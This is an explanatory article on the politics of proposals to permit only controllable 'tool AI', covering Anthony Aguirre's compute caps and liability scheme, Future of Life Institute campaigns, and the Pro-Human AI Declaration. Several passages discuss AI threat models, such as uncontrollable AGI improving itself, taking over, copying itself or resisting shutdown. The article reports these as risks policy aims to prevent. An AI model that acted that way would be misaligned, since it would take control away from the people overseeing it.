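# The political reception of proposals to allow only tool AI

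## What a tool-AI-only policy asks for

A tool-AI-only policy would allow artificial intelligence (AI) that remains a tool under human control and ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence or both. Its most prominent advocate is the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Since 2025 the idea has spread from essays to open letters, opinion polls and a bill in the US Congress. Technology companies, the White House and some of the people who worry most about AI have opposed it. Supporters argue that people can get nearly all the benefits of AI, especially in medicine and science, without building machines that nobody knows how to control.

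The terms have no settled meanings. Tool AI here means AI that people build to serve purposes they have chosen, under their control and without broad autonomy. One example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It does one job extremely well and a biologist decides what to do with the answer, so a tool-only law would allow it. AGI means AI that performs about as well as skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, and campaigners usually mean systems that also act on their own. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all such tasks. A tool-only law would clearly prohibit an agent that could run a company by itself, planning, negotiating and writing its own software better than human experts, with nobody approving its decisions.

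"Tool AI" began as advice to designers. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticized an AI-risk nonprofit for neglecting tool AI, which he considered safer than agents. A tool would work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one, while an agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that even an AGI could work as a tool, and he was already answering the objection that tools would turn into agents. By 2025, campaigners were demanding that governments adopt the idea, but they used "tool AI" to mean the alternative to AGI.

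### Keep the Future Human

The fullest statement of the programme is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a long essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is its executive director. Aguirre wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and what he calls full AGI, a system that does essentially all human cognitive work, unaided, at or above the level of top experts. A model that performs like a typical professional, or even like an expert in many fields, would stay legal, under rules that tighten as models approach the prohibited level. He considers the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence unacceptable. AI that lacks at least one of the three can still be a tool, though sometimes a dangerous one, and he compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

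He names four instruments:

- **Accounting.** Developers would count and report the computation behind any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train or runs at more than 10^18 operations per second. An operation here is a single addition or multiplication.
- **Caps.** Governments would limit the total computation behind a model's output, at first to 10^27 operations, about fifty times the estimate he cites for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They would also limit running speed, at first to 10^20 operations per second.
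- **Liability.** Companies that build or operate systems combining all three properties would pay for harm whether or not anyone proved fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Builders of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim an exemption.
- **Licensing.** A regulator would sort models into tiers. At the bottom a developer would only have to notify it, and at the top a developer would have to supply numerical guarantees of safety and controllability before development began.

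Enforcement would rely largely on hardware. Very few companies can make the specialised chips, and Aguirre points out that manufacturers can build in locks that tie a chip to a location or shut it down when a licence lapses. He also wants the United States and China each to decide against superintelligence for their own reasons and then to sign an agreement that both can verify.

Only the caps on computation are outright bans, and they set a firm numerical limit aimed at superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a cap would have to be quite low to stop AGI. He also expects the caps to need tightening, or to lose their relevance, as programmers learn to get the same performance from less computation. For AGI, he relies first on liability, which would work more like a very strong deterrent than a ban, and later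 on licensing. He starts with liability because regulation takes years to pass and he expects companies to hold back while their own leaders carry the risk.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human site, Aguirre proposes that the US government run an "Apollo project" for controllable AI. It would pay for security features on chips, scientific research that uses AI, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as a working off-switch. Permitted systems could be general and powerful so long as people made the key decisions. If a system did act on its own, its makers would have to estimate the chance of failure numerically and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields.

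He admits that cures for diseases would come later than they might with AGI, which he calls "a real cost", and he still expects AI tools to displace a great many workers. His answer to whether society could manage such tools at all is "a clear...maybe". He does not want AGI ruled out forever, and writes that people might one day choose to build a controllable one, once they have the science to do it safely and have debated the matter worldwide.

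### Five demands that are easy to merge

Press coverage tends to group tool-only policy with every other call for restraint on AI. These calls make at least five separate demands, and a hypothetical model shows how they differ. Suppose a company wants to train a system more capable than anything on the market. It will work unsupervised for weeks and match but not outperform the best specialists at nearly every job people do at a computer. Training will take 5 × 10^26 operations, half of Aguirre's cap.

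A tool-only policy that covers AGI would forbid this system, whatever its size, because it is autonomous, general and expert all at once. Under Aguirre's scheme, the company would get no licence without guarantees of control that nobody can currently give, and it would face strict liability if it went ahead anyway. The company could expect much lighter treatment for a passive version that answers questions and takes no actions, although Aguirre grants that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive.

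A conditional prohibition on superintelligence would allow the same system, because it equals the best humans but does not surpass them. The leading example is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signers want development prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. What the prohibition would cover depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, writing for the Future of Life Institute, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced (thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*), describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on *essentially all* of them.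 A somewhat better version of the imaginary system could be illegal under the first definition but legal under the second.

The statement's demand overlaps with tool-only policy, since Aguirre's own ban could also be lifted one day. But a tool-only policy can also prohibit AGI that falls short of superintelligence, which the statement does not.

A pause would stop the training run simply because the system is more capable than those that exist, so even the passive version would have to wait. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute campaigned for a six-month halt to training models larger than GPT-4. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said this did not mean banning other AI research or products already in use. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) sets no end date and wants training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 to stop until people know how to build such systems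 safely and keep them under democratic control. That is close to a conditional prohibition, with a threshold that every leading model of 2026 exceeds. People probably confuse a pause with a tool-AI-only policy partly because the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023 and now argues for tool AI.

Pacing would let the company proceed, but more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One of them, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has since called for a slowdown now, but Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing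 "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". One measure he favours is a waiting period, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The company could train the imaginary system but would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait.

Mandatory standards would let the company build the system and release it if it passes. Amodei argued for such standards in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how slowly legislation moves. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By November, Stanton reports, he wanted the government to be able to block any release, or even training inside a company,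 that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Such an order would feel like a ban to the company, but the regulator would have to justify it for that one system, and another developer could still build an AGI that passed.

Many people hold one of these positions and reject a neighbouring one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers five principles for legislation. Three set standards (risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies) and two concern pacing, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers of the July letter, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". Standards also leave open how fast development should go. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state safety laws for frontier AI called on the laboratories to agree on a framework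 for pacing, in a statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Although their laws already set standards, they thought that only coordinated pacing was likely to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei and Aguirre disagree about whether people can control powerful AI. Amodei believes that companies can build it safely, which would make tests and extra time the right things to ask for. Aguirre thinks that people could not control a superintelligence, so no test result would reassure him. He adds that many of the dangers of AGI, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, would remain even if engineers could make it do exactly what they wanted. People who accept his view will usually accept mandatory standards as well, because his plan includes licensing and audits, but supporting standards does not give someone a reason to accept his view.

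Supporters of a tool-only policy don't necessarily want to slow the industry. Hardin presents the Statement on Superintelligence as a call for innovation through controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His reading makes the prohibition close to a set of mandatory standards.

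Campaigners choose among these words carefully because the choice affects who will sign. Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*) credited the July letter's broad support partly to its drafters' decision to write of pacing and avoid "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and complained that opponents ignored the difference. Supporters also blur the difference. Aguirre combines two separate findings in one sentence when he writes that large majorities want slower, more careful AI development and that they do not want smarter-than-human AI. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down has endorsed pacing, and perhaps a pause, but has not said whether AGI should be legal.

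## The Future of Life Institute's campaign for tool AI

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for an AI pause drew more than 30,000 signatures. The institute went further in *Our Position on AI* (2024), supporting a pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium on superintelligence lasting at least 15 years. Under the last of four headings, it said that people could get the vast majority of what they want from AI, including health advances and scientific breakthroughs, "without runaway general AI capabilities". Within months, its president had put that point at the centre of a campaign. The institute has kept talking about tools since then, but it has changed both the danger it warns of and what it asks governments to do.

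### Tegmark's alternative to an AGI race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, made the case for tool AI in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2024. He attacked a strategy that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, call the "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and use the lead to gain military superiority. It would then share the benefits with countries that came over to its side.

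Tegmark thinks the entente strategy fails whichever side one favours. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it, so he calls this a suicide race. His argument assumes that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He points out that most alignment work trains language models not to *say* bad things, rather than not to *want* them. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid of a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan. By his account, advocates of the entente agree that AI could take over and differ from him only in predicting that they will keep control of theirs.

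Tegmark's alternative was to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defined as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". Governments would allow every AI tool that met national safety standards, with light rules for the equivalent of hammers and heavy ones for the equivalent of fentanyl. AGI would have to wait for approval, as a new drug does, and a company seeking approval would need to quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. Tegmark cited a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour for jet engines and a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year for reactors. The standards would cover development as well as release, because an uncontrollable system could do damage before anyone sold it. He expected the United States and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then to press other countries to follow. He thought this would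 be worthwhile even if it meant waiting another couple of decades for AGI.

Tegmark's definition depends on control and does not mention autonomy. An agent that ran a company by itself would qualify as a tool if its maker could show, with numbers, that people could control it. Aguirre's later scheme is stricter about autonomy, at least when it is combined with generality and high intelligence. Tegmark's version is easier to win support for because it covers almost everything people like about AI, and even today's military systems. But "tool AI" then comes close to meaning any AI that passes the safety test, and designing that test becomes the hard part.

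In November 2024 a congressional commission on US-China relations recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The institute replied in a newsletter issue, *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, sent to more than 43,000 subscribers. In it, Tegmark argued that a system better than humans at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and so could improve itself at a terrifying rate. The issue also promoted his talk at the WebSummit technology conference, where he called tool AI "awesome" and said AGI was so uncontrollable that China wouldn't want it either. This was still an argument about national security, and it would have meant most to people who already followed AI policy.

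In March 2025 Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, which set out the first detailed policy for tool AI. The Future of Life Institute promoted the essay on its website as "our plan to keep humans in control" and promised podcast listeners "the extraordinary benefits of Tool AI". The institute seems to have recognized that few people would read a long, technical essay, so it offered more than $100,000 in prizes through the *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* for digital media that brought the essay's ideas to a wider range of people and motivated them to act. Entrants could submit videos, stories, infographics or interactive demonstrations until 30 November 2025, according to the contest listing. By then the institute had launched something much shorter, which far more people had heard of than the essay.

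### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public gives its "buy-in". It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how to measure buy-in.

More than 700 people had signed by the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Stuart Russell and two of the most cited AI researchers alive, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Other signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, the Vatican's AI expert Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the singer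 will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had organised a 2023 letter about the risk of extinction from AI, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. It soon counted more than 50,000 signatures. In autumn 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed 134,015, more than four times the pause letter's total.

The demand does not mention tool AI, which probably helped the institute collect such a list of signatories. Someone who wants AGI but fears superintelligence can sign, and so can someone who dislikes both superintelligence and AI tools. Bannon and Rice only had to agree on one thing that companies should not build, whereas compute caps and criminal liability for executives would have given them a great deal to disagree about.

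The omission also had drawbacks. The statement does not promise the benefits that distinguish tool AI from a plain ban. Aguirre told reporters on launch day that many people want powerful AI tools for science, medicine and productivity, but AFP led with a call to stop development. The statement also does not mention AGI, the main target of the essay the institute had spent the year promoting. So none of the 134,015 signatures can be counted as support for a tool-only policy, although some of the signers surely want one.

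Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, and other critics objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and ignored how hard it would be to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety, which reported the exchange, placed the statement between its own 2023 letter, which was meant to establish that experts agreed about the risk, and the institute's pause letter, which called for a specific policy within a set time.

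Ball's complaint is accurate, but it would apply to almost any petition. Alexander's defence is a prediction, and a little evidence now supports it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Nobody has shown that the statement led to the bill, and the many other developments in AI by then may have prompted it instead.

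### "Protect What's Human"

In February 2026 the institute launched its next campaign, "Protect What's Human", which was aimed at voters. Hardin (2026) reported in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it "could spend up to $8 million". The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state. Several of these states were considering AI laws. The institute presented the campaign as a response to the industry's political action committees, which were spending heavily on the 2026 elections.

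The campaign had two 60-second advertisements, which Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, identifies as "Hands" and "Wisdom". Both show scenes of everyday life, including farmers in their wheat, carpenters at work, and children riding bikes, reading and talking with their parents. The narrator of "Hands" says that Americans have always had tools, but "they never replaced the people who held them". In *'Protect what's human'*, written for the United Arab Emirates newspaper The National, Combs (2026) quotes the question in "Wisdom" of whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us". The closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI." None of the lines that the institute and reporters quoted mention superintelligence. The advertisements still refer to tools, but as objects a carpenter holds, and the danger they present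 is that a machine will take over the carpenter's work or a friend's place.

The demands had changed too. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that at a "bare minimum" the country needed safety rules and outside testing before companies released AI systems. He compared AI to medicines, saying that a drug company has to find out whether a new pill increases suicidal thoughts, but a company can release a chatbot to several hundred million people without any outside check. He was calling for mandatory standards, which a legislator could adopt in full while leaving AGI legal.

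It isn't clear how much of the $8 million the institute spent. Combs reported the figure as the size of the campaign, but Hardin had given it only as a maximum. The only public state total is $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertising in North Carolina. There seems to be no public account of the rest, or any measurement of whether the advertisements influenced voters or legislators. In its newsletter, the institute described an Illinois law as America's strongest AI safety bill, but Illinois was not among the campaign's first five states.

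Research on public opinion probably explains some of the change in message. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The advertisements dwell on those two worries. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told the newspaper that no other issue had Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the broadcaster Glenn Beck fighting for the same thing. All four had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles the institute helped launch in March 2026.

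The press treated this campaign more favourably than critics had treated the statement, though its coverage did not always present the campaign as the institute wanted. The headline on Combs's article described an advertising blitz against AI, but the organisers insisted that they were not against technology: "It's pro-human." Cardinal & Pine's reporter agreed with them and wrote that the threat was neither paranoia nor science fiction.

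### "A Better Path for AI" and the Pro-Human Assembly

By the spring of 2026, the institute had a policy essay about AGI and a set of advertisements about jobs and children. Aguirre's essay series "A Better Path for AI", which came out in May, connects these concerns. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, the podcast episode that presents the series, he describes four races among companies. They compete for attention with feeds that keep teenagers scrolling, and for attachment with chatbots that pose as girlfriends. The third race, automation, is to build systems that take over whole jobs, and the fourth, superintelligence, is to build a machine that outperforms everyone. Aguirre argues that all four can concentrate power and weaken people's control over their own lives.

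If he is right, a bereaved parent, a laid-off clerk and a researcher who fears extinction have the same opponent, and the same remedy would help all three. He proposes purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed by liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. *Keep the Future Human* covers much of the same ground. The main change is that the new series begins with harms readers may already have encountered.

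The campaign's argument is weakest where it connects the first races to the last, the race to superintelligence. A companion chatbot can do terrible harm without being a step towards superintelligence, and a law that made such products safe would do little to stop a company from training a much more capable model in private. Liability may be the best way to connect the two problems, because it would apply both to companies that sell chatbots and to companies that train more capable models.

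Other campaigners returned to the language of tools. Ekō, which runs mass petitions, gathers signatures for the declaration with a promise of "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". Its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), says that the declaration's backers asked for help in making this the largest public campaign on AI in history. The institute's own appeal, *Protect what's human*, warns of "increasingly powerful and uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans", combining the older fear of losing control of AI with the newer fear of being replaced by it.

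On 15 September 2026 the institute brought its allies to Washington for a one-day Pro-Human Assembly. The New York Times counted several hundred people there, while the Future of Life Institute puts the figure at more than 650. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, a preview for Axios, described the aim as human-controlled AI, but the guests brought their own demands:

- Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*.
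- Bannon wanted executive action, because he thought that Congress would take too long, and he wanted to cut China off from American chips.
- Casar called for an end to the AI arms race, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).
- Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, had told Curi that politicians should promise to make safety as important as innovation.
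- Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children, and had warned against accepting a bad AI law in exchange for a good online safety act.

Several of these go well beyond tool AI, and others fall well short of it. Bannon's chip embargo was part of the entente that Tegmark had attacked two years earlier, although Tegmark objected mainly to the racing. Curi thought it "far from settled" whether such alliances would turn into policy. But the institute did get both a socialist senator and a Trump ally to the assembly, which few groups in Washington can do.

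### Who pays for the campaign, and how it lobbies

The institute was founded in 2014, and soon afterwards Elon Musk funded a programme of grants to academics working on AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Part of that gift serves as an endowment.

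According to its *Finances* page, the institute takes no money from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build AGI, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among those it would refuse. Buterin remains its largest donor "by far" but has no part in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has also donated, is one of its five directors and takes part in its decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

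The page also mentions more than 1,800 donations over the years. The institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 report $45.2 million in contributions, all but about $37,000 of it from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with Aguirre on its board. Lightcone's money presumably comes from Buterin's gift, since the institute says that it covered the gap between its income and spending that year from funds that work as an endowment. The institute is therefore independent of the industry it criticises, but also of the public, because small donors give too little to rein it in by leaving.

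The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025. More than half, $26.7 million, went to other charities as grants, which makes the institute an important funder as well as a campaigner. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, less than the maximum budget for "Protect What's Human" alone. The institute has more than 35 full-time staff across the United States and Europe.

Much of the institute's lobbying gets less attention than its letters. In Europe, it pushed for the EU's AI Act to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and it counts their inclusion as a success. In April 2026, it commented on draft rules for enforcing the act. In the United States, it published papers in July 2026 on child safety, on legal responsibility for catastrophic harm and on why the law should treat AI as a product and never as a person.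 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. The institute has also filed a brief in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, and it publishes an index that rates AI companies on safety. People can sign up for its alerts about when to act.

The Future of Life Institute tends to release new polls around big launches. It released one with the Statement on Superintelligence, and its *New Poll* (2026) appeared in the same month as the declaration. Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations whose joint work includes developing messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

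Most of this activity aims at standards and liability. Calls for bans appear mainly in the open letters and in Aguirre's essays. This division is sensible if legislators will pass standards but not bans, but a state official who deals only with the lobbyists might never learn that the institute wants AGI prohibited.

### The charge that distant risks crowd out present harms

An older criticism holds that talk of AGI helps the companies building it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make this criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They published it a month before the Statement on Superintelligence and mention the institute only once, as an influential organisation. They mainly criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today,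 and effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good.

Loi and colleagues begin with the arithmetic of extinction risk. If even a 1% probability of extinction is multiplied by all the generations that might otherwise live, the result will outweigh anything that affects only people alive now, including any violation of their rights. Loi and colleagues consider the precision false because the probabilities come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened. They add that the companies find this worry convenient, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and won't matter if everyone is dead. Meanwhile, a company can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence and avoid answering for discrimination, working conditions or the water its data centres use.

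The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, has a related complaint. It thinks talk of AGI in general gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while present systems affect people's lives.

Some of these criticisms do not apply to the Future of Life Institute. Loi and colleagues object that AGI enthusiasts treat its arrival as inevitable, when they should treat it as a policy outcome that societies can promote or avoid. Aguirre and Tegmark make much the same argument and have based a campaign on it. A ban on AGI would also be inconvenient for the leading companies, which are racing to build it. And Tegmark's case in *The Hopium Wars* does not depend on the interests of trillions of future people, because he argues that AGI would endanger people alive now.

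The complaint about attention is harder to dismiss. In 2023 the institute answered that one set of laws could deal with both present and future harms. In a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth-led group, it asked for three US policies to address what the title called "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". But the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, which got far more news coverage, were about future systems. Since February 2026 the institute has responded more practically by spending its advertising money on messages about jobs, children and relationships, and by working on chatbot harms in Florida.

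That answer brings the opposite risk. A voter who responds to "Hands" wants protection for workers and children, and a legislator could provide both with testing rules and a liability law. Neither would then have any particular reason to ask for a ban on superintelligence.

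## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and its left-right coalition

The Future of Life Institute combined both sets of concerns in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which it released on 4 March 2026. Its 33 principles include a ban on superintelligence and protections for children, workers and consumers. The endorsers include teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders, Steve Bannon, and the group that urged Bernie Sanders to run for president in 2016. They clearly have a common opponent, but it is less clear how much of the declaration's programme they all support.

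### A closed meeting in New Orleans

The coalition wrote the text at several workshops and then met to ratify it (Hardin 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Max Tegmark sent the invitations. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes a trial meeting in Manhattan and then a gathering of about 90 people at a New Orleans Marriott, where nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The institute's PDF of the declaration dates the New Orleans meeting to 26–28 January. The guests met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, and the institute has kept the guest list private. Aguirre opened the meeting by telling the guests that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated.

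The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. It had invited people from the industry to a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed those principles and now lead companies racing to build AGI. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that leaving companies out was "a very deliberate design choice", because their size and money had let them dominate other events. Aguirre added that only the US government could have restrained these companies, and that it was now backing them.

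Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of the people in New Orleans, so at most five or six of them opposed it. Joe Allen, who used to cover technology for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, was surprised at how quickly they agreed, but he also told NBC News that the text was "the product of painstaking consensus" (*Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group*, 2026). Both descriptions may be right, since the hard bargaining probably happened at the earlier workshops. The 94% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute chose the guests and left out the companies that would have to pay for these rules.

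The published principles are also narrower than some of what the guests agreed on. Allen recalled agreement that no lethal weapon should run on AI alone, but the only weapons the principles mention are weapons of mass destruction.

### What the principles would allow and forbid

The preamble describes two possible paths. One is a "race to replace" people, first as carers and companions and then in most jobs. On the other, "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" would increase what people can do, strengthen families and communities, and improve health and prosperity. The word "tools" does not appear again. None of the 33 principles explains what a tool is or how a regulator would recognise one, and none mentions AGI. Tool AI is the programme's positive vision, while the principles cover what companies must not build, what they must test and when they must pay.

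The seven principles under "Keeping Humans in Charge" are the closest to Aguirre's original scheme. One repeats the conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence almost word for word. The principle does not define superintelligence, which leaves open how far a machine must surpass people before the ban applies.

The ban on what the declaration calls "reckless architectures" has no such condition. It prohibits companies from designing AI so that it can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The ban on self-improvement would matter most to the industry today. When Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, one of his two main reasons was AI's growing ability to improve itself. Read strictly, this principle could forbid much of the work that frontier developers now do with AI, but a lenient reading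 would allow that work if an engineer approved each step. The declaration doesn't specify which reading applies, so a legislator would have to decide.

The off-switch principle requires that operators can promptly shut down any "powerful" system. A company can do this with a model in its own data centre, but if anyone can download the model, nobody can shut down every copy.

Another principle would require "highly autonomous" systems "where controllability is not obvious" to be reviewed before development. The reviewers would have to be independent of the industry and able to prohibit a project. This would cover the imaginary system described earlier, which a ban on superintelligence alone would allow. So this is the closest the coalition comes to prohibiting AGI, although the declaration doesn't name a reviewer or specify what a company would have to prove.

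The Pro-Human AI Declaration omits Aguirre's limits on computation. It also drops his objection to combining autonomy with generality and high intelligence, at least as a fixed rule, because it lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" so long as they can still override the machine. It keeps criminal penalties for executives, which apply to banned products aimed at children and to systems that cause catastrophic harm. The October 2025 statement contained nothing so specific. Bannon and Susan Rice, who had both signed that statement, also endorsed the declaration.

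The other 26 principles cover a great deal of ground:

- **Concentration of power.** The drafters oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts of AI companies. They want the benefits shared broadly, and democratic support before AI transforms work or civic life.
- **The human experience.** Companies could not exploit children's emotional attachment to a chatbot. They would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and to label AI-generated content that people might mistake for human work.
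- **Agency and liberty.** AI could never become a legal person, and nobody should design a system that would deserve to be one. People could have their personal data deleted from training sets, along with anything a company had inferred from it.
- **Responsibility.** Developers would be liable for defects, with time limits long enough for harms that emerge slowly. An AI that does the work of a doctor, lawyer or therapist would owe the same duties to the client.

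Many of these rules would apply to tools too, because a chatbot that its maker fully controls can still make a teenager dependent on it. The coalition's parents and teachers need these protections even if no one builds AGI.

### What a signature commits anyone to

More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed, as did the Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. Signatories from the right included the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. ControlAI, PauseAI and other AI safety groups also signed. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor signed as individuals.

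The declaration's website now names about 300 organisations, but only a few dozen of them could put political pressure on a member of Congress, and most of those were listed at the start. The list also includes a firm that makes guitar pickups, an entry that reads only "Self", and Travel By Crystal. Several names appear twice.

Members of the coalition had different reasons for joining, and none had to accept the others' reasons. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' federation, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that the institute's views closely matched the guardrails her union had written for AI in schools. Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, spoke of inequality and the psychological effects of life online. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of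 "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists want to use technology to change or surpass human nature.

Signing the declaration also commits a signatory to little. According to the PDF, signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so someone who dislikes a particular principle can still honestly sign. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, published its reservations beside its name. It strongly supports the "animating vision" but thinks some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they become policy. This is a substantial reservation, because liability is the main way the coalition proposes to make companies pay for harm.

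The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the declaration. It is a separate body from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, which the Future of Life Institute at first listed as the signatory. Nguyen's article repeated this mistake before correcting it. A reader who saw only the first version would have thought that most of the American labour movement had endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

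This looseness is partly deliberate, and it makes agreement easier. A union and an evangelical association probably would not yet have agreed on the wording of a liability statute, but they can both endorse "shared prosperity", which a trade unionist may take to mean bargaining over wages and a free-market conservative may take to mean economic growth. A legislator drafting a law would have to choose between those meanings.

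### Humans First and the populist right

Many of Bannon's supporters see AI as a new stage in their old quarrel with Silicon Valley, which helps explain why they would join a campaign that opposes the Trump administration's AI policy. The declaration's preamble includes a warning they would recognise, about an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The PDF links to "The Merge", a blog post by Sam Altman, presumably as an example.

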